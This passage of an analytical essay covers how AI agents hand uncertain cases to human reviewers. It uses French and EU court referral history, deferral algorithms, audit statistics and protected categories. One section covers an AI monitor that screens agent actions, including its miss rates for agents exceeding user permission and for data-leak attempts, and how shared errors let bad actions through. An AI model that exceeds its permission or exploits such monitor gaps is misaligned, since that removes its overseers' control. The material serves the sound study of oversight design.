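France went further with a law of August 1790 that required courts to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. This applied where the law was silent as well as where it was ambiguous. Carpentier, in *Constitutionally conforming interpretation in France*, traces the requirement to distrust of the courts, which had sometimes struck down royal laws under the monarchy. The revolutionaries wanted judges to be no more than a mouthpiece of the law. In one referral, the Tribunal of Cassation, France's highest court, asked what several articles of an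 inheritance law of January 1794 meant. Jacqueminot reported on the question for a special commission in the 39-page *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*.

By 1801 Portalis, Tronchet and their colleagues drafting the new Civil Code wanted to end the practice. In their *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code*, they complained that courts caused disastrous delays by sending people to the legislature whenever they found no law or an obscure one. The legislature was also making law for disputes that had already begun, which was retroactive and invited suspicions of bias. If it answered every question, it would have to pass new laws daily, and private interests would besiege it. It was no less likely than a court to be misled, and nobody could overturn its decisions the way a higher court could overturn a judge's.

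They made an exception for criminal cases. If no law forbids what someone did, the state leaves him alone. But two neighbours who both claim a field need an answer, whether or not a law provides one. Criminal law therefore has a safe fallback that civil law often lacks. Similarly, a company whose agents refer cases to humans can tolerate slow answers when doing nothing is harmless, but not when goods such as fish would spoil in the meantime.

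The courts were not eager for more freedom. Desrayaud (2019), in *Juge et partie*, studied their comments on the draft code and found that they mostly expected to apply its letter. Judges who may not reason by analogy will find many gaps. For example, the draft spared people in their seventies, married women and unmarried women from prison for debt, but the appeal court in Amiens thought that judges could not extend this exemption to widows unless the drafters changed the wording.

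Article 4 of the Civil Code reversed the approach by requiring judges to answer such questions themselves instead of referring them. Under the March 1803 version, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024), a judge who refused to decide on the pretext that the law was silent, obscure or insufficient could be prosecuted for denial of justice. But the judge's decision settled only the case at hand. Portalis and colleagues denied judges the power to lay down general rules, and expected consistency to come from a growing body of decisions that later judges would consult. A narrower kind of referral, for deadlocks between the highest court and the courts below it, lasted in various forms until 1837.

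This history is evidence against sending every doubt to one busy central body, but it is weaker evidence for letting agents decide for themselves. French judges were trained, they heard both sides, and a higher court could correct them before much harm was done. An agent that buys the wrong pump may have no such review. The Prussian commission's many volumes would also be less of a problem for an agent than for a judge, since a program can search thousands of rulings in seconds.

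### Questions to the EU Court of Justice

The European Union also uses referral, but with limits that Prussia and France lacked. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can suspend its case and ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg for a *preliminary ruling*. The Court interprets the law, and the national court applies the interpretation to the facts. Since courts in all 27 member states follow these interpretations, one answer can settle many cases.

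The Court of Justice of the European Union received 580 such requests in 2025, according to its *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). Answers took 16.9 months on average, down from 17.2 in 2024. Italian courts sent 110 of the requests, largely because of one concept in asylum law, the "safe country of origin". Polish courts sent 63, mainly about consumer contracts and consumer credit. A few unclear provisions can therefore produce a large share of the questions. Across all types of case, the Court received 889 and closed 774, so its backlog grew to 1,322.

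Lower courts may ask, while courts whose decisions nobody can appeal normally must. Under the 1982 CILFIT ruling, even those courts need not ask if the Court has already settled the point or if the right answer is obvious beyond reasonable doubt. The first exception reuses an earlier answer, but the second depends on the national court's own confidence, which carries the same risk as an agent that asks only when its own confidence is low. To reduce that risk, CILFIT requires the court to be convinced that courts in other member states would find the answer equally obvious. An agent could similarly put the question to several different models, though models trained on similar text may share a misreading.

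Ovádek finds in *Judicial Proceedings in the European Union* that the number of requests has risen over the decades in most countries. It should have fallen if precedents gradually used up the supply of questions. The EU has also gained members and passed many new laws, so we can't estimate *β* from the trend. But it suggests that a company that keeps changing its products and rules shouldn't count on its referrals dwindling.

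Since 2008 the Court has had an urgent procedure for matters such as detention and child custody, which usually brings an answer within a few months. Agence Europe's *2024 was marked by internal reform of EU institution* reports that in October 2024 the Court also began handing requests in six areas to the General Court, the EU's second court. In 2025 it kept 580 requests and transferred 65, of which 24 concerned value added tax and 18 the rights of passengers whose transport was delayed or cancelled. The rest concerned customs, excise duties, tariff classification and emissions trading. The Court of Justice still receives requests first and keeps those that raise broader questions of principle.

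The transfer removed about a tenth of the requests, and the average duration fell too little to attribute the drop to the transfer with any confidence. A national court can suspend a tax dispute for 17 months, but few agents can wait that long in the middle of a task. For agents, this kind of procedure suits questions about what a norm should mean from now on, while someone closer to the work decides the current case.

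### Rules drawn too widely

A hurried manager might turn the pump order into the norm "In an emergency, order on one quote." An agent might then treat a shortage of laptops as an emergency. A supplier that hears of the norm has a reason to delay its offer until no competitor has time to respond.

If reviewers get 2% of their answers wrong, about 2% of decisions will be wrong on average, whether each answer is used once or 500 times. But reuse concentrates the mistakes: each wrong answer used 500 times causes 500 wrong decisions of the same kind. This justifies taking much more care over answers that will be reused. If three people each spend an hour on an answer that applies to 500 cases, their combined time is only about 22 seconds per case.

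Before a new norm takes effect, the company can run it against past cases to see which decisions it would have changed. If it would have allowed 40 single-quote orders that managers refused, the wording is too broad. This test covers only past cases, so the norm should also set limits on price and circumstances, and the agent should have to ask again when a case falls outside them. These limits can also be too tight. If the manager's answer covers only cooling pumps from one maker, agents will have to ask again about nearly every breakdown, and sharing the answer will no longer save work.

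Whoever writes an answer should also mark which part of it is binding. French constitutional law does this. Since 2010, a party to a court case can argue that a statute violates the constitution. The judge may pass the question to one of the two highest courts, which decides whether to send it on to the Constitutional Council. Carpentier explains that the Council can uphold a statute on the condition that courts interpret it in a certain way, and that this interpretation binds them only if it appears in both the Council's reasons and its formal ruling.

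In 2017, for example, the Council considered a law that let a minister keep extending a person's house arrest during a state of emergency. The Council allowed extensions beyond twelve months only if the person posed a particularly serious threat and the authorities produced new evidence and considered the time already served. Courts had to apply these conditions, but the Council's general statements about what the constitution means have only persuasive force. A manager could similarly separate an instruction, such as "order on one quote if the stock will spoil first", from his passing remark that the quote rule is a nuisance.

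### Reviewers who contradict each other

Two agents may ask two managers the same question and get opposite answers. The store then holds both, and the company's next action depends on which one an agent happens to retrieve.

An agent can also collect contradictory answers by asking again. If each of three managers has an independent 30% chance of approving a request, an agent that keeps asking until one agrees will get approval 66% of the time. This can happen without any intent to get around a refusal, for example if the agent's program treats refusals as failed steps and retries them. The system should therefore search the stored answers, including refusals, before it asks another manager.

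When two answers conflict, a higher tier has to choose between them. Until it does, the earlier answer can stand, or the agent can take whichever course is easier to reverse. Letting the first answer bind makes decisions consistent, and Chen's results support binding decisions. But it also means that a mistake by the first reviewer lasts until someone challenges it. France ended its deadlocks in 1837 by making the highest court's second ruling in a case binding on the lower court. A company could also have its managers vote, but an even split probably means that the company has not decided what it wants, and a vote would hide that.

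### Answers that go stale

The manager gave permission based on a list of suppliers, their prices and the contents of one cold store. All of these can change, just as Waymo's fleet outgrew its confirmation checks.

An expiry date is the simplest remedy, but the work of renewing answers grows with the number stored. A company with 4,000 answers, as in the earlier example, would have to review about 11 a day to check each one yearly. Checking each one every 90 days would mean about 44 reviews a day, which would take more than four hours at six minutes each. The reviewers' load therefore stops falling at some point, even if no new kinds of case appear. It takes less work to record the facts behind each answer and reopen the answer when one of them changes. That works for prices and contracts but less well for facts that nobody thought to record.

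Withdrawing an answer can also leave agents unable to finish tasks they have started. When the Constitutional Council strikes down a statute, it can delay the effect of its decision to give parliament time to amend the law. A company could likewise let agents complete orders they have already placed under the old answer, unless that answer turned out to be dangerous.

### Agents with different owners

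A higher tier can settle a conflict only if both sides answer to it. In the earlier deadlock over whether payment or delivery comes first, each agent asks its own manager, and each manager confirms his company's rule. There is still no sale, even though both referrals worked properly.

Neither manager may give orders to the other company's agent, so authority has to come from something both companies accept, such as a contract, the rules of a marketplace, an arbitrator or the law. The Court of Justice can bind courts in 27 countries because their governments agreed to this by treaty. The two companies could agree in advance that a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, and then neither agent would need to ask a manager.

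If companies make agreements in pairs, the number of agreements grows as quickly as the number of pairs of agents, whereas each company needs to sign a common set of rules only once. But somebody must write the common rules and settle disputes about them, and large companies may have more say in this than small ones.

Without any agreement, doing nothing is usually the safe course for a purchase, but it can cause problems on a street. If two driverless cars from different companies meet in a narrow lane and each company's remote assistant advises waiting, both cars block the lane. Traffic law or a police officer on the spot has authority over both cars, but a remote assistant has no authority over either company's rules or the other company's car.

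Companies could still learn from each other's answers by sharing a store of cases, which would be much larger than any one company's. They could leave out the names of the parties, as Prussian judges did. But another company's answer is only advice. France's highest courts treat each other's readings of the constitution in roughly this way. In 1996 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, found a constitutional principle against extraditing people for political reasons. According to Carpentier, the Constitutional Council has neither recognised nor denied that principle.

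An agent has to record who gave each answer and on whose behalf. If the seller's agent writes "a manager has approved payment in advance", the buyer's agent needs to know whether that manager works for the buyer or the seller. If the manager works for the seller, the buyer's agent still has no permission to pay.

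## Choosing which cases go to a person

Even if agents reuse every answer they get, new kinds of cases keep arriving, and reviewers have limited time each day. The company has to choose which cases go to reviewers and which the agents settle alone.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970 on pattern recognition. A machine should refer a case to a person when the expected loss from deciding it exceeds the loss from referring it. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of *c*. If the machine's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected loss from deciding is 1 − *p*, so the machine should refer the case when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*.

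*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the cost of asking a person, *c*, is 0.2. For a yes-or-no question, the machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise asks. The rule doesn't require telling a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because the answer is "yes" either way. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets *c* differ from case to case, so the bar for asking can be higher for a question that takes an hour than for one that takes a minute.

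The rule charges the same price for asking however often the person gets the answer wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains how this can fail when one model hands its doubtful cases to another. Some cases that the first model finds hard are even harder for the second, so handing them over makes the results worse. The same can happen with a tired manager who knows less than the agent. The value of a referral therefore depends on both of them:

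*gain = loss from a wrong decision × (agent's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error)*

### Ranking cases by the minute

Suppose the duty manager has 20 minutes left in his shift, and five questions are waiting that would take him 42.

| Case | Agent's chance of error | Manager's chance of error | Loss if wrong | Minutes | Gain | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an apology | 50% | 10% | $40 | 4 | $16 | $4 |
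| Late refund | 40% | 10% | $500 | 3 | $150 | $50 |
| Unusual contract clause | 30% | 10% | $20,000 | 20 | $4,000 | $200 |
| Pump on a single quote | 20% | 5% | $20,000 | 10 | $3,000 | $300 |
| Destroying a suspect batch of fish | 5% | 1% | $50,000 | 5 | $2,000 | $400 |

If he starts with the most uncertain cases and skips any that no longer fit, he handles the apology, the refund and the pump, and gains $3,166. If he starts with the largest gain, the contract takes all 20 minutes and he gains $4,000. If he ranks the cases by gain per minute, he handles the fish, the pump and the refund in 18 minutes and gains $5,150. This ranking puts the fish first even though the agent is least uncertain about it, and the apology goes out without his review even though the agent's decision there is no better than a coin toss.

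Most of the day's cases haven't happened yet in the morning, so a company can't sort them like this in advance. It can instead set a cut-off, say a gain of $50 per minute of a reviewer's time, and have agents refer every case above it. The cut-off is too high if reviewers are idle and too low if the queue keeps growing. The right cut-off has little to do with wages. A manager may cost the company a dollar a minute, but his time is worth $50 a minute if the best case he leaves out would have gained that much.

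Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a version of this for deciders who can each take a fixed share of the cases. The best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from each decider's expected accuracy and gives the case to whoever has the highest remainder. Their program learns these prices as it runs, raising a decider's price whenever that decider gets more than its share. They tested it on images, text and bank records, including one pairing of a human annotator with a neural network, and it consistently made fewer errors than assigning cases at random. The method treats all cases as equally important and equally long, so a company would still have to account for differences in both.

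The cut-off should also change during the day. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise platforms that keep cut-offs fixed while the numbers of available reviewers and incoming posts change. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the queue to Chow's rule, so that the system refers a question only if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the loss from delaying later questions. This corrects the rule for how long an agent should wait, which ignored that delay.

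In the main experiment, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. With these penalties, the best policy never refers an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, and it refers fewer answers as the queue grows.

The system first has to estimate how reliable its model is. Saketos and colleagues had language models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement to measure confidence. This worked reasonably well on school mathematics but was nearly useless on medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On those questions, a version of the system that used the agreement score without adjusting it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version that learned from the experts' answers.

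A system that learns from experts gets the right answer only to the questions it refers to them. If it wrongly estimates that it does well on some type of question, it stops referring those questions and gets no answers that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume the worst about its performance on each type until it has received enough expert answers. Their experts always answer correctly, which makes referral look better than it would be with real reviewers.

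### Learning to defer

Developers can add Chow's rule to a finished model. In *learning to defer*, they jointly train the model and the choice of when to hand a case to a person. Madras and colleagues proposed this in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave it the mathematical form that most later work builds on.

The model gets "defer" as an extra possible answer. Each training example includes the correct answer and a human expert's answer. Training raises the model's score for the correct answer and, if the expert was right, also its score for "defer". In use, the model hands over a case when "defer" has the highest score. With enough data, this approximates comparing the expert's chance of being right with the model's. The model would keep a case in which it is 60% sure and the expert is right 55% of the time, but hand over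 one in which it is 90% sure and the expert is right 97% of the time. Chow's rule with a cost of 0.2 would hand over the first case and keep the second.

Joint training also lets the model specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider this a weakness because, if the reviewers are suddenly unavailable, the model has to decide the cases it never learned to handle. A surge in cases would have the same effect.

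In their own system, one model estimates the right answer, another estimates how likely each expert is to be right, and a solver distributes a batch of cases without exceeding anyone's workload. The system can learn from records in which only one expert judged each case, which is what most companies have. They tested it on synthetic applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% and clearly beat the earlier method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

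Alves and colleagues also point out that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate rises and she may look worse than her colleagues. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that the company can compare people fairly.

Newer systems allow for reviewers whose accuracy changes during the day. The system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) counts how many cases a person has already handled. It was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, at every split of the work between person and machine. But the reviewers were simulated, and on one set their accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and then fell towards 40% to 50%. As with Turan's simulation, the benefit depends on the assumed fatigue curve.

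*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) does not assume a particular curve. Its system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases to her when her record worsens. It beat methods that ignore time in tests with simulated experts, whose changes in performance partly followed those of real annotators. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also allows the available experts to change, as they do when people work in shifts.

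Uncovered cases are hard for all of these methods to handle. If one decision in a thousand is uncovered, a record of 100,000 decisions contains only about 100 examples. Those examples would fall into about 16 kinds, according to the growth formula used earlier with *β* at 0.6, and some kinds would appear only once. The next uncovered case may be of a kind that isn't in the record.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested how two learned-deferral methods perform on unfamiliar inputs compared with five methods that hand over a case when a measure of the model's uncertainty is high. They used about 101,000 photographs of the retina, roughly 3% of which showed glaucoma. On photographs with added noise, one of the learned methods consistently handed over images it would have classified correctly and kept the ones it got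 wrong. Even on ordinary photographs, it had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it could classify them.

Some of the five uncertainty measures did better, but one did badly throughout. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried photographs from a different camera, every model classified them too poorly for a comparison of deferral to be meaningful. The study covers one disease and two learned methods, so it gives reason for caution about learned deferral but not enough evidence to judge the approach as a whole.

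*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) adds a separate detector that sends unfamiliar cases to a person. This should catch some gaps in the rules. But the pump order may look familiar, with a common product from a known supplier at a normal price. It is exceptional because of the purpose of the quote rule, which a detector of unusual data is not designed to assess.

Learning to defer also requires knowing whether the expert was right, but an uncovered case may have no right answer until the manager gives one. His "chance of error" in the table is partly fictitious in such cases.

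### An AI system as the reviewer

One way to reduce the number of referrals that reach people is to have another AI system decide most of them. Claude Code's *auto mode* does this for permission prompts, 93% of which users were approving. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without review. For most other actions, a second model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it checks again, this time reasoning before it decides. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the matter to the user.

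The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own request. A full handoff package would include those explanations. When Anthropic added them, along with the results of earlier actions, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that had gone too far.

In March 2026 Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage | Both stages |
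|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, missed out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the measured rates hold, though, the system performs well. Given 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, it would block about 17 bad requests and four good ones, and let about three bad ones through. A human reviewer who catches 40% of bad requests would miss 12. If people reviewed only the requests the system blocked, they would have about 21 cases to check instead of 1,000.

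Later tests also favour auto mode. In the experiment where testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so having a person check those would have added very little. Among real sessions flagged by a safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them could explain part of that gap.

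For referral, the kind of mistake matters more than the rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Referral exists to settle whether someone with authority has permitted a particular action. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test built around ambiguous permissions, in which auto mode missed 81% of 142 actions that exceeded the permission given. This account is second-hand and the cases were deliberately difficult, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does suggest that an AI reviewer is weakest when authority is unclear.

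The agent and its reviewer may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to err in the same way, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Using a different kind of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models were wrong in the same places. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model.

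In the example with 20 bad requests, suppose the reviewer misreads ten of them the same way the agent does and always approves those. It would then miss about 12 instead of three, which is no better than the inattentive human. Tests with planted commands can't reveal this problem, because the agent never chose those commands.

A company that replaces human reviewers with an AI system loses some independent judgement and a person who answers for each decision. Proponents can reply that a reviewer who approves nearly everything provides little of either, and that whoever switches the system on remains responsible. A human reviewer's authority to waive rules is harder to replace. An AI reviewer should block the pump order under the quote rule because nobody has authorised it to waive the rule. The company could let it waive the rule for orders up to, say, $5,000, but an $18,000 pump would still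 go to the manager. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Acting first and auditing later

If an action is easy to reverse, the agent can take it without asking, and a person can check a random sample of such actions later. Most of these actions never receive human review, unlike the provisional ones described earlier.

If 1% of decisions are faulty, the chance that *n* random audits all miss the fault is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. About 300 audits therefore give a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty decision. At six minutes each, they take 30 hours. If one decision in a thousand is faulty, the company needs about 3,000 audits for the same chance.

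These numbers barely depend on how many decisions the agents make, so auditing is attractive at scale. A company with 10,000 agents needs about the same 300 audits as a company with 100. If auditors recognise only 40% of the faults they look at, however, the company needs about 750 audits. Random samples also miss faults concentrated in rare kinds of case. If one decision in 10,000 is an emergency order, 300 audits will probably include none, so the company should sample such orders separately or check them all.

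Faulty decisions accumulate until an audit finds one. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions a day, 1% of them faulty, and auditors check 30 of each day's decisions. On average, they find the first fault after a little over three days, by which time the agents have made about 33 faulty decisions. Someone then has to trace and reverse the rest, which is a nuisance if refunds were late and impossible if fish were destroyed.

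The manager can judge the purchase on Monday, but he can no longer decide whether to make it. In return, he has time to think, because he isn't bound by the agent's deadline. An audit can also find gaps that the agent never noticed and so never referred, and it shows how the agent performs on the cases it doesn't refer, on which a system that learns only from referrals gets no data. These benefits seem reason enough to audit some decisions even where referral works well.

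### Leaving the gap to the agent's judgement

A company can also give its agents principles and let them settle uncovered cases themselves. Anthropic takes this approach to the general conduct of its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does contain. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out such rules itself, and to find the best action when the rules "fail to anticipate" a case. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the constitution as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude.

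For the food company, this would mean telling the purchasing agent why the quote rule exists. If the rule is meant only to prevent overpaying on planned purchases, the agent can reasonably conclude that it should buy the pump before the stock spoils. Nobody has to wait, and the reviewers' workload does not grow with the number of agents.

This option loses the most benefits of referral, because no one else looks at the case and no person with authority has agreed to the exception. Copies of one model are also likely to repeat a misjudgement wherever the same case comes up.

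Proponents can reply that rules also fail at scale, and that an agent is hardly safer if it follows the quote rule while the stock spoils. They can add that good judgement includes knowing when to ask, so an agent that understands why the company reserves exceptions for managers will refer the pump order without a rule telling it to. This is a good answer when the company has settled its aims, but it makes the decision to refer depend on the same judgement that the referral was supposed to check.

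### Cases that should always reach a person

A pure cut-off applies in the same way to every kind of case. Many people reject this for irreversible actions and for decisions that affect someone's rights, such as dismissing an employee or refusing a benefit.

The main reason to require a person's approval for irreversible actions is that estimates of the risk may be wrong. In the table, the agent has a 5% chance of being wrong about destroying the fish. If the true figure is 2%, the gain from asking falls from $400 to $100 a minute, and if it is 20%, the gain rises to $1,900. Nobody knows the chance of a rare error precisely, and a later audit can't undo the destruction. A fixed rule that a person must approve it doesn't depend on the estimate.

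The objection is that such categories quickly become too large. Strictly speaking, a category for irreversible actions would include every sent email. If 1% of the two million daily decisions in the earlier example fall into a protected category, they need 250 reviewers of their own. With fewer, reviewers will approve the protected cases routinely. Mandatory cases also take time away from other cases. If the contract in the table must go to the manager, it uses up his 20 minutes, and the company gains $4,000 instead of $5,150.

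The rights-based argument for sending a case to a person doesn't depend on accuracy. Someone who loses her job may be entitled to a decision by a person who can listen to her and answer for the result, even if a machine would be right slightly more often. Choosing cases by expected gain ignores that entitlement. But a manager who spends 29 seconds on her file gives her very little of that, so under this argument, reviewers must spend time on a case as well as sign off on it.

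A company could keep the protected list short and assign it separate reviewers, so that its cases don't compete with others for reviewers' time. It could also forbid some actions instead of referring them. In auto mode, for example, the reviewing model is designed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Forbidding an action takes no human reviewer's time, but the rule may later block a case its author would have wanted to allow.
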